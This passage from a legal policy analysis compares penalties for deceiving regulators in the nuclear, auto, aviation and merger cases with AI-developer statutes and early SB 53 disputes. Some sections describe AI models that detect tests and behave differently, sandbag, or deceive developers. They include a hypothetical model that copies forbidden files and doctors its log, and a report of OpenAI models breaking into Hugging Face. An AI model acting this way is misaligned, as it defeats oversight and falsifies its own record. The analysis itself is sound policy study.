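Geisen accepted that his statements were false but said he had not known it when he made them. The jury found beyond a reasonable doubt that he either knew or had deliberately avoided knowing, though the trial judge called it a close case. The NRC also tried to ban Geisen from the industry. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011), a majority of the NRC's own judges on the board found that the agency's staff had not proved he knew, even under the lower civil standard of proof, and the commission upheld the decision.

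Much of the disagreement concerned one interview. A former NRC investigator testified from his notes that Geisen had admitted watching the inspection videos in August 2001, before the company sent its letters. Prosecutors relied heavily on this testimony, but the board's majority gave it no weight because it contradicted other evidence about what Geisen did that month. If two careful tribunals can disagree about what one manager knew after years of investigation, prosecutors will often struggle to prove which employee of an AI developer knew a safety report was false.

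### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model in the United States, and it must disclose any device that changes how the emission controls work. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they concluded they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat.

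The EPA publishes the sequence of speeds that a car follows on rollers during the official emissions test. Volkswagen's software recognized the sequence and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars.

In 2012 some Volkswagen cars began to break down, and engineers suspected the extra strain of running in test mode. Volkswagen responded by refining the cheating software. From 2014 cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test, using the angle of the steering wheel as an additional cue. The company told regulators that the update improved durability and emissions.

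In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from cars driven on real roads, which differed sharply from the official results. California's air regulator, working with the EPA, ran its own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For about 18 months employees answered with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. Employees also deleted files before the company admitted the truth in September 2015.

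In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* lists the crimes as conspiracy, importing goods by false statements, and obstruction under section 1512(c), the evidence-tampering provision. The conspiracy covered violating the Clean Air Act and deceiving regulators and customers. Volkswagen paid another $1.45 billion to settle civil claims over the pollution and false customs declarations.

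These figures cannot show how much Volkswagen paid for the deception alone, because the same software violated environmental rules and hid the violation. Only the obstruction count dealt purely with the cover-up, and the Justice Department announced a single fine for all three counts. The largest sums went toward repairing the harm, under settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion that Volkswagen agreed to in 2016 over the cars and their pollution.

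The courts also punished Volkswagen's employees more harshly than the Davis-Besse engineers. Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with American regulators for the company, got seven years in prison, and James Liang, an engineer, got 40 months.

### How far an AI model resembles a cheating car

Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test. An official test then doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use, and a regulator who repeats it will get the same clean result. On the road, Volkswagen's software did not recognize that emissions were being tested, because the cues it relied on, such as a still steering wheel, were missing. Testing AI models under conditions close to ordinary use could work for the same reason, although a capable model may notice subtler cues.

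The comparison with AI models fails on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat and a manager authorized it, so prosecutors could charge people who knew. A model can learn to cheat in training without anyone at the developer wanting or noticing it, and then no person has lied. Investigators could also look for the cheat in Volkswagen's code, but a model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read the way they read code.

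The comparison with Volkswagen is closer once a developer knows that its model behaves better in tests than in use. Volkswagen's employees could have committed a crime by misleading regulators about the cheating software for 18 months, even if the software had been an accident. A developer that kept sending a regulator the test scores as evidence of safety would be in much the same position.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

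Before airlines can fly a new model of aircraft, a group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training their pilots need. The group relies on the manufacturer to explain how the aircraft differs from earlier models. Boeing wanted pilots of the 737 MAX to need only a short computer course, because time in a flight simulator is expensive for airlines.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing had told the FAA group that MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, discovered in a simulator that it also operated at low speeds. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Boeing later admitted that the two men then kept the change from the group. The FAA's training report and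 the manuals that airlines gave their pilots left MCAS out.

The group learned about the change after a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer prosecution for conspiring to defraud the United States. Most of this was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, so the penalty only took back the gain, as at Davis-Besse. Prosecutors did not charge Boeing with any crime over the design of MCAS, so the whole criminal penalty was for deceiving the FAA.

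Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that the company had scapegoated him. A jury acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. The acquittal does not contradict Boeing's admission outright, since wire fraud required proof that Forkner had schemed to cheat airlines out of money. But it meant that no court had held any individual responsible for the lying Boeing had admitted.

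The agreement with Boeing also proved hard to enforce. In 2024, months after a panel blew off a MAX in flight, the Justice Department found that the company had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of its terms for choosing an outside monitor. In May 2025 the department offered a new agreement without a guilty plea. Boeing would pay a second $243.6 million penalty, $444.5 million more for the families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance programs. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He thought the agreement did too little to hold Boeing accountable but concluded that he had no power to block it.

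Judge O'Connor found in 2022 that the 346 people would not have died without the deception, because an informed FAA would have required better training. Courts rarely find so clearly that a lie to a regulator can do as much harm as the defect it conceals.

### Facebook's answer about WhatsApp

Under the EU Merger Regulation, companies seeking approval for a merger can be fined up to 1 percent of their worldwide turnover for giving the European Commission false or misleading information, whether deliberately or carelessly. The regulation therefore covers the half-truths that the Supreme Court left outside section 1014 in *Thompson*.

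When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion, the European Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could combine the two services' data. Facebook said in its application, and again in reply to a question, that it could not reliably match users' accounts automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this.

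The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017, an amount it had reduced because the company cooperated and admitted the violation. The merger was lawful, so there was no underlying offense to compare the fine with. The approval also stood, because the Commission had considered in 2014 what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts and had approved the deal anyway. The fine therefore punished only the damage to the process. It was well under 1 percent of the price of the deal, so it is hard to call it a strong deterrent.

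Facebook's own announcement exposed the false answer. In a similar case, a third party revealed that General Electric was already offering customers a more powerful offshore wind turbine, after the company had told the Commission it was not developing one. The Commission fined General Electric €52 million in 2019 for the false statement.

### False answers under the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 separates civil from criminal penalties more clearly than the other laws discussed here. It requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children from harmful material. A company that fails usually faces a civil fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Breaking a safety duty is a crime mainly when a company defies a formal order from Ofcom, the regulator, over certain duties to protect children.

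A person who responds to Ofcom's demand for information commits an offense if their answer is false in a material respect and they know it is false or are reckless about whether it is. It is also an offense to destroy or alter the information to keep it from Ofcom, or to encrypt it so that Ofcom cannot understand it. These offenses carry up to two years in prison. Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company commits an offense, the manager does too if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

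Under the Act, people can therefore go to prison for lying about safety but mostly not for failing to provide it. A large platform could still lose billions of pounds for a safety failure, but an employee who drafts a false answer to the regulator personally risks prison.

In its early enforcement of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom imposed civil fines on companies for failing to answer its requests, rather than for lying, and for inadequate age checks. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in the United States, arguing that the Act could not bind an American company. In November Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site, £50,000 for lacking proper age checks and £5,000 for not answering a request. In December it fined AVS Group, which ran pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate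 age checks and £50,000 for not answering.

In the Itai and AVS cases, the fines for refusing to answer were a tenth and a twentieth, respectively, of the fines for the safety failure. That gap is tolerable when Ofcom can visit a website and see that it has no age checks. But if the regulator had no other source of information, as with an AI model that a company uses only internally, the company could avoid the much larger fine by saying nothing.

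Ofcom has fined companies for inaccurate answers, but under older rules for video platforms. It fined TikTok £1.875 million in 2024 for giving wrong figures on how many people used its parental controls. In 2025 it fined the owner of OnlyFans £1.05 million for saying that its software required further proof of age from anyone who appeared to be under 23, when the threshold was actually set at 20. The company learned of the mistake from the software's supplier. Both companies reported their own errors to Ofcom and were fined anyway, which may encourage others to check their answers before sending them but also gives them less reason to report errors afterward.

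| Case | Penalty for the deception | Penalty for the underlying fault |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | $28.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Volkswagen | $2.8 billion criminal fine, which also covers conspiracy to break the Clean Air Act | $1.45 billion in civil penalties, which also cover false customs declarations |
| Boeing | $487.2 million in criminal penalties | No criminal charge |
| Facebook | €110 million | None, because the merger was lawful |
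| Online Safety Act, maximums | Two years in prison for an individual | Usually £18 million or 10 percent of revenue |

### What made the duties workable

Each letter from Davis-Besse had a cover sheet that listed the employees who had written or reviewed it, with room for each to sign and date. Investigators could see from the sheets whom to question, though the sheets did not prevent the lies. One engineer testified that he was uncomfortable signing because the letter exaggerated the inspections, but he signed. Having many signers also let each person rely on the others. Siemaszko filled in the table's entries for 1996 without having seen that inspection, and the person who calculated the risk accepted a colleague's word for it.

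The Online Safety Act deals with this better by putting one named manager in charge and making it an offense not to take reasonable steps. Prosecutors then have less need to prove what the manager knew, which is what the two tribunals disagreed about in Geisen's case. But a manager could face prosecution for a subordinate's lie, so the law has to define reasonable steps fairly clearly.

Records were more useful than signatures in establishing the truth. The prosecution's expert could count the visible nozzles years later because the plant had kept its videos, and an internal report still contained the 1996 estimate of 50 or 60 percent. Section 50.9 also covers records that a company must keep, so the NRC could fine FirstEnergy for a false record of the cleaning in 2000, separately from anything it wrote in the letters.

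Boeing's case shows why companies also need a duty to correct what they have told regulators. By Forkner's own account, what he first told the FAA was an honest mistake, and the deception began when he learned the truth and said nothing. A law against false statements is a poor fit for this, because he made the statement before he knew it was false. Safety reports on AI models will often become outdated in the same way, since engineers keep finding new abilities in a model after they have described it. The NRC's two-day deadline is a useful precedent, but it runs only from when a company recognizes that a fact is significant. A stricter rule would run from when the company learns that something it told the regulator is no longer true.

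*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers adopt the nuclear industry's documentation practices and aviation's outside validation. The cases support this recommendation, with the reservation that documentation helps only if someone outside the company compares it with the facts. Davis-Besse's operator had extensive paperwork and Boeing worked under one of the most demanding certification systems in any industry, yet both deceived their regulators on a central point of safety.

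Independent tests caught Volkswagen before anyone at the company confessed, and they did not require proof of what anyone knew. The EPA later made the company test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that the independent testers had used. An independent check would also have helped at Davis-Besse, where the evidence was already on tape. The NRC official who had watched Geisen's excerpts reviewed the same tapes during the 2002 investigation and saw far more acid than he had expected. The agency could probably have learned this in 2001 by taking the tapes and watching them in full.

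## What AI statutes say about false statements by developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that penalize AI developers for false or misleading statements, and a bill in Congress would add a federal penalty. The fines for lying under these laws are no higher than those for breaking a developer's main safety duties, and some are much lower, whereas some criminal cover-ups carry longer sentences than the wrongs they hide. But the AI laws cover many half-truths that American criminal law does not punish.

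### California's ban

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The law, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

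A second ban applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and may not mislead anyone about whether they are following it.

Neither ban depends on who hears the statement, so a company can break the law in a press interview as well as in a letter to an official, whereas section 1001 covers only federal matters. The word "misleading" also covers many of the true but misleading answers that the literal-truth rule excludes from perjury. If the trials in the earlier example were part of assessing the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, the executive's true answer about March could put her company in breach of SB 53.

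SB 53 exempts false statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, but the state does not have to prove that anyone knew a statement was wrong. Suppose a manager announces that a model passed a safety test. If she knows it failed, the exemption does not apply. If she believes it passed but never looked at the results, she is honest but probably not reasonable, so the exemption probably does not apply either. If she relied on a careful test that later turned out to be flawed, the exemption should protect the company.

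This standard avoids disputes over what a person knew, like the one in Geisen's case. It suits large companies, where the person who writes a report may know less than the engineers who ran the tests.

SB 53 imposes no general duty to volunteer facts, but it requires specific reports. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. This gives officials some information about models they would not otherwise know to ask about.

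### New York and Illinois

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026 that takes effect on January 1, 2027. As the National Law Review summarized it, the original version barred developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended ban in nearly the same words as California's. In that description, the New York ban covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the description doesn't mention knowledge or limit the ban to particular documents.

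According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's bans and good-faith exemption almost word for word. The audits begin in 2028. Auditors see unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and their report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements.

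An outside auditor could catch a false claim like the one FirstEnergy made about its inspections by comparing it with the company's records. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, though it is not allowed to make the payment depend on the result. It can also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, which would make a complicated falsehood harder to prove later.

### One ceiling for lies and other breaches

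Under SB 53, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same maximum applies to making a false statement, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and violating the developer's own framework. Illinois also uses one scale for all of these, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same two figures for New York.

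In California and Illinois, these fines apply only to large developers. Both laws also prohibit smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but neither sets a fine for those developers.

Lawmakers had considered much larger fines. Late changes to California's SB 53 lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. New York's amendment cut the state's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million.

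A false statement is a separate violation, so lying increases the total penalty a company could face. A developer could owe $1 million for breaking its framework and another $1 million for publicly denying it. This is the modest version of the legal model, in which a cover-up carries an additional penalty no larger than the one for the original wrong.

A $1 million penalty for false statements may not be enough to deter lying. The hypothetical company in the deterrence section still found it cheaper to conceal its violation when the penalties for the violation and for lying about it were both $1 million.

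The fines are also small for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit might cost a developer far more.

### Lower fines for misleading European regulators

Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from the authorities, or from the bodies that certify AI systems, faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, and to €35 million or 7 percent for using AI in a prohibited way.

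A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €300 million for an ordinary breach and €100 million for misleading the regulator about it. If lying cut the chance of discovery from 50 to 10 percent and investigators exposed one lie in five, as with the invented company, it would pay an average of €150 million if it was honest and €50 million if it lied. The lower ceiling is hard to justify for a deliberate lie that hides a serious breach, though it makes sense for a careless error in a form, which Article 99 also covers.

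Article 101, which covers developers of general-purpose models, sets the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent for all violations. It applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the act or gives the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request. It also applies to a developer that refuses to answer or to let the Commission evaluate a model. A developer therefore can't lower its maximum fine by staying silent, as it might under a law that punished silence less severely.

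The Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of the fines under Article 99 therefore won't apply until then.

Both articles cover information that companies give to officials and certifiers, but not misleading statements made in an interview. The European penalties are therefore narrower than California's ban, but they fit the usual rationale for process offenses more closely.

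### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed provisions are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no further action as of September 9.

Section 4(d) would require a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it released a new frontier model or substantially modified an old one. Section 4(e) would forbid it to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding," any subject the report must cover. A report that listed the ten failures in March but omitted the successes in April would convey a false impression.

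Section 4(e) is stricter than the criminal statutes in that it has no materiality requirement. The required subjects include the results of risk assessments and the languages a model supports, so a knowingly false statement about whether a model supports Portuguese would technically be a violation.

In other respects section 4(e) is much weaker than SB 53. The government would have to prove knowledge, so a careless manager who never looked at the test results would probably escape liability. The ban also covers only the transparency report, not the developer's framework, its reports of safety incidents, its quarterly summaries on internal models or anything its executives say in public.

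The bill has the same exception as SB 53 for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the exception matters less here because someone who knowingly makes a false claim is rarely acting in good faith. It might protect a developer that knowingly simplified a technical result for ordinary readers or rounded a figure.

Any breach of section 4 could cost up to $1 million, and each day it continues would count as another violation. If a court treated a false report as a continuing violation while it stayed online, a report left up for 100 days could cost up to $100 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The daily count gives a company a reason to correct a lie quickly. It probably does not help when an honest report later turns out to be wrong, because the company did not know of the error when it made the report. Boeing's silence about MCAS also began with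 an honest statement that later turned out to be wrong.

A separate provision sets a fine of $10,000 a day for false information in a large developer's registration statement, the same as for not filing one. Illinois also sets the same fine for both violations, at $1,000 a day.

### Lies to the verifier and by the verifier

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

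After each assessment, the developer would have to report the findings to the department. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, and this provision does not require proof of knowledge. But no provision expressly penalizes a developer for lying to the verifier. The developer must give the verifier timely access to records and staff, and the department could argue that providing a forged record does not count as giving access. Adding lies to the verifier to the list of violations would be simpler.

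Section 5(o) forbids the verifier itself to knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in its reports and opinions. The bill sets no fine for this, but section 3 directs the department to write rules under which a verifier must lose its license if the department finds that it failed to meet its obligations, including section 5(o). For an organization whose business depends on the license, losing it could be worse than a fine. The penalty does little to deter an individual employee who could move to another firm, although an officer must sign each assessment report and certify that it is accurate and omits nothing material.

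The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims can sue only for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and they must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

If the verifier determined that something the developer had told the department in one of these reports was no longer accurate, the verifier would have to file a new report within seven days. Boeing's case shows why such a duty is valuable. The verifier would have less reason than the developer to stay silent, but the developer's engineers would usually learn of the error first.

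### Defying an order costs more than lying

The bill's heaviest penalties are for developers that defy an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop using or releasing a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years, but the bill has no prison term for false statements.

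The bill makes it much cheaper for a developer to prevent a suspension order by lying than to disobey one. Suppose a model earns its developer $5 million a day, and the Secretary would suspend it if she knew how dangerous it was. If the developer defied the order, it would lose a net $5 million a day after paying the fine. If it hid the danger in its report to the department, it would pay at most $1 million a day for that violation and keep the other $4 million, even if it was certain to get caught.

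Existing criminal law would narrow this gap, because the bill doesn't exempt developers from section 1001. An employee who knowingly lied in a report to the Commerce Department could still go to prison, though one who submitted a merely misleading report probably could not.

| Law | Statements covered | Must the speaker know? | Maximum fine for a false statement | Maximum fine for other breaches |
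|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any about catastrophic risk or following the framework | No, but reasonable good-faith statements are exempt | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York | Any about catastrophic risk | No | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| Illinois | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| EU, Article 99 | Replies to authorities and certifiers | No | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €15 million or 3%, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses |
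| EU, Article 101 | Replies to the Commission | No, negligence is enough | €15 million or 3% | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | A model's transparency report | Yes | $1 million a day | $1 million a day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order |

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks. That would probably displace the state bans on false statements. A misleading interview about catastrophic risk, which can violate SB 53 today, would then be lawful unless it broke a general law, such as one against deceiving consumers.

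### When the model deceives its developer

The state bans apply to companies, but a model's deception can also create a legal duty for its developer. SB 53 requires developers to report *critical safety incidents*, which include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act have nearly identical definitions.

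In California, deception is the only kind of reportable incident that does not require actual harm. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Lawmakers seem to have treated deception as a warning sign worth reporting before anything goes wrong.

Suppose a company uses a model internally, and the model copies files it was told not to touch, then edits its own activity log to hide the copying. No human has lied, so no one has committed a false-statement offense. But California requires the company to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it if the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A large developer that does not report it can owe $1 million.

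The definition does not cover a model that deceives an outside evaluator or a user but not its developer. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails a test, is harder to classify. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception should not apply to a test of hacking skill, but the state would still have to show that the model was subverting controls or monitoring and that its behavior meant a materially greater risk.

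The rule also depends on the developer finding the deception. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which might tempt a company not to look for incidents. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act start a 72-hour deadline when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company could not delay that deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion, but it could still avoid gathering the facts. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight.

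### Voluntary testing by the federal government

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Section 1001 still applies to developers that take part.

In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court held that section 1001 covers any matter within an agency's official, authorized functions, even if the agency has no power to issue binding rules on it. Larry Rodgers had volunteered two false stories, telling the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped and later telling the Secret Service that she was involved in a plot to kill the president. The agencies spent more than 200 hours investigating.

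Testing AI models under a presidential order probably meets that standard. A developer that submitted a weakened model and knowingly described it as the version it planned to release could therefore be committing a crime. The lie could be material even if the government had no power to block the release, because it could affect which tests officials ran or whether they warned other agencies.

Section 1001 would not require a developer to join the program or tell officials everything it knew. Its concealment clause applies only where there is a legal duty to disclose, and a voluntary program may not create one. The government could reduce this problem by asking participants to certify that their answers were complete, so that a knowing omission would make the certification false. Section 1001 is less certain to cover lies told only to a private contractor that did the testing.

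### Employees who know about the lie

These penalties depend on someone discovering the false statement, which a developer's own employees are well placed to do. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of the act, including a false statement, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

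Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors each quarter. They do not have to inform a director whom the employee has accused.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lawyer or press officer who noticed that a public statement contradicted an internal report might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, and it offers no reward for reporting.

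Even so, whistleblowers could make a $1 million fine more effective. Suppose they raised the chance of discovering the invented company's violation from 10 to 25 percent, and of exposing the lie from 20 to 30 percent. Lying would then cost the company $550,000 on average, more than the $500,000 cost of honesty.

Illinois has similar whistleblower protections. New York's final law omits them, along with third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section either. Its limits on state law concern disclosures by developers rather than employees, so California's protections would probably survive. The bill wouldn't add any protections for workers elsewhere.

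### Vagueness, free speech and saying less

A company may struggle to know when a statement about catastrophic risk is misleading, because nobody can measure the chance that a model will help cause a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about it. But "materially misleading" is a familiar term in securities law, and courts have applied it to opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. By analogy, a developer could say it believed a model posed little risk, but not if it left out that its own safety team had concluded the opposite.

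The free-speech objection is stronger against the ban in California's SB 53 than against a law about statements to regulators. In *Alvarez*, the Supreme Court accepted laws against lying to officials, but SB 53 also covers what companies say in public debate. The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, but it is less clear whether a chief executive's essay on the dangers of AI counts as advertising.

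In a similar case, *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike over its public replies to claims that its suppliers mistreated workers. California's supreme court held 4–3 that the replies were commercial speech, so the ordinary law against false advertising applied. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding that question, and Nike settled. SB 53 carries less risk of harassing lawsuits in one respect, because only the state attorney general can sue for the fines.

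A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that companies may avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since silence is safer than a statement the state might call misleading. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where companies don't have to speak. It would be a loss, because researchers and the public learn a good deal from what developers volunteer. The effect is probably limited while the maximum fine is $1 million and reasonable good-faith statements are exempt, but a fine large enough to deter serious lies would also give cautious lawyers more reason to keep employees quiet.

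Lawmakers could reduce the problem by banning misleading statements only in required reports and replies to regulators, with larger fines than California's. Developers couldn't satisfy that rule by staying silent, and their employees could speak more freely elsewhere. However, a company could mislead the public in an interview without breaking the rule.

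## The first disputes over candor by AI developers

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. Larger disputes followed in the summer and fall of 2026, including a lawsuit by the State of California. The record consists of accusations, company replies and a few admissions, and none of the disputes appears to have produced a finding against a developer so far.

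### A standard the company wrote itself

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, also titled *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the model as the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous abilities. OpenAI added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

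The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating triggered a further promise in OpenAI's framework. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53's rules, which require developers to follow their published frameworks and be honest about them.

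OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework requires the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify the intended meaning.

The dispute is about whether the framework requires the safeguards for any model with a high cyber rating, or only for one that also has long-range autonomy. Under the first reading, OpenAI's own rating of the model required them. Under the second, the answer depends on the model's autonomy, which OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure. The company relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped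 global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and does not appear to have announced any result since. The issue came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguards for models in large-scale internal use.

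To prove that OpenAI made a false statement about its compliance, California would have to establish what the framework required and show that OpenAI had not done it. It would then have to overcome the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The framework's ambiguity makes the requirement harder to establish and makes a mistaken claim of compliance look more reasonable.

Under *Bronston*, the questioner is responsible for being clear, but here no opponent asked a question. OpenAI wrote both the promise and the statement that it had kept it. In contract law, courts read an unclear term against whoever drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule, and courts are often reluctant to resolve doubts against a defendant who faces a penalty. Volkswagen could not have relied on ambiguity in its own promise, because regulators had set the emission limits and the test.

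Letting developers write their own standards also rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to monitor every internal model that scores above 50 percent on a named test, and another promises "appropriate monitoring" for models with "significant autonomy". A single log could be enough to prove that the first had broken its promise, while the second could argue for years about whether it had broken its own. Both face the same maximum fine, so the developer that made the more useful promise takes the greater legal risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires little more than that a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The company therefore also controls how easily others can show that it broke the plan.

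Lawmakers could require developers to resolve ambiguous wording in their safety frameworks before they release a model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have done this. SB 53 already lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's clarification may have been sincere, but it appeared in the safety report for the model it exempted, which makes it hard to distinguish from an excuse.

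### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit arm, OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of both endangering and misleading the public. It alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them.

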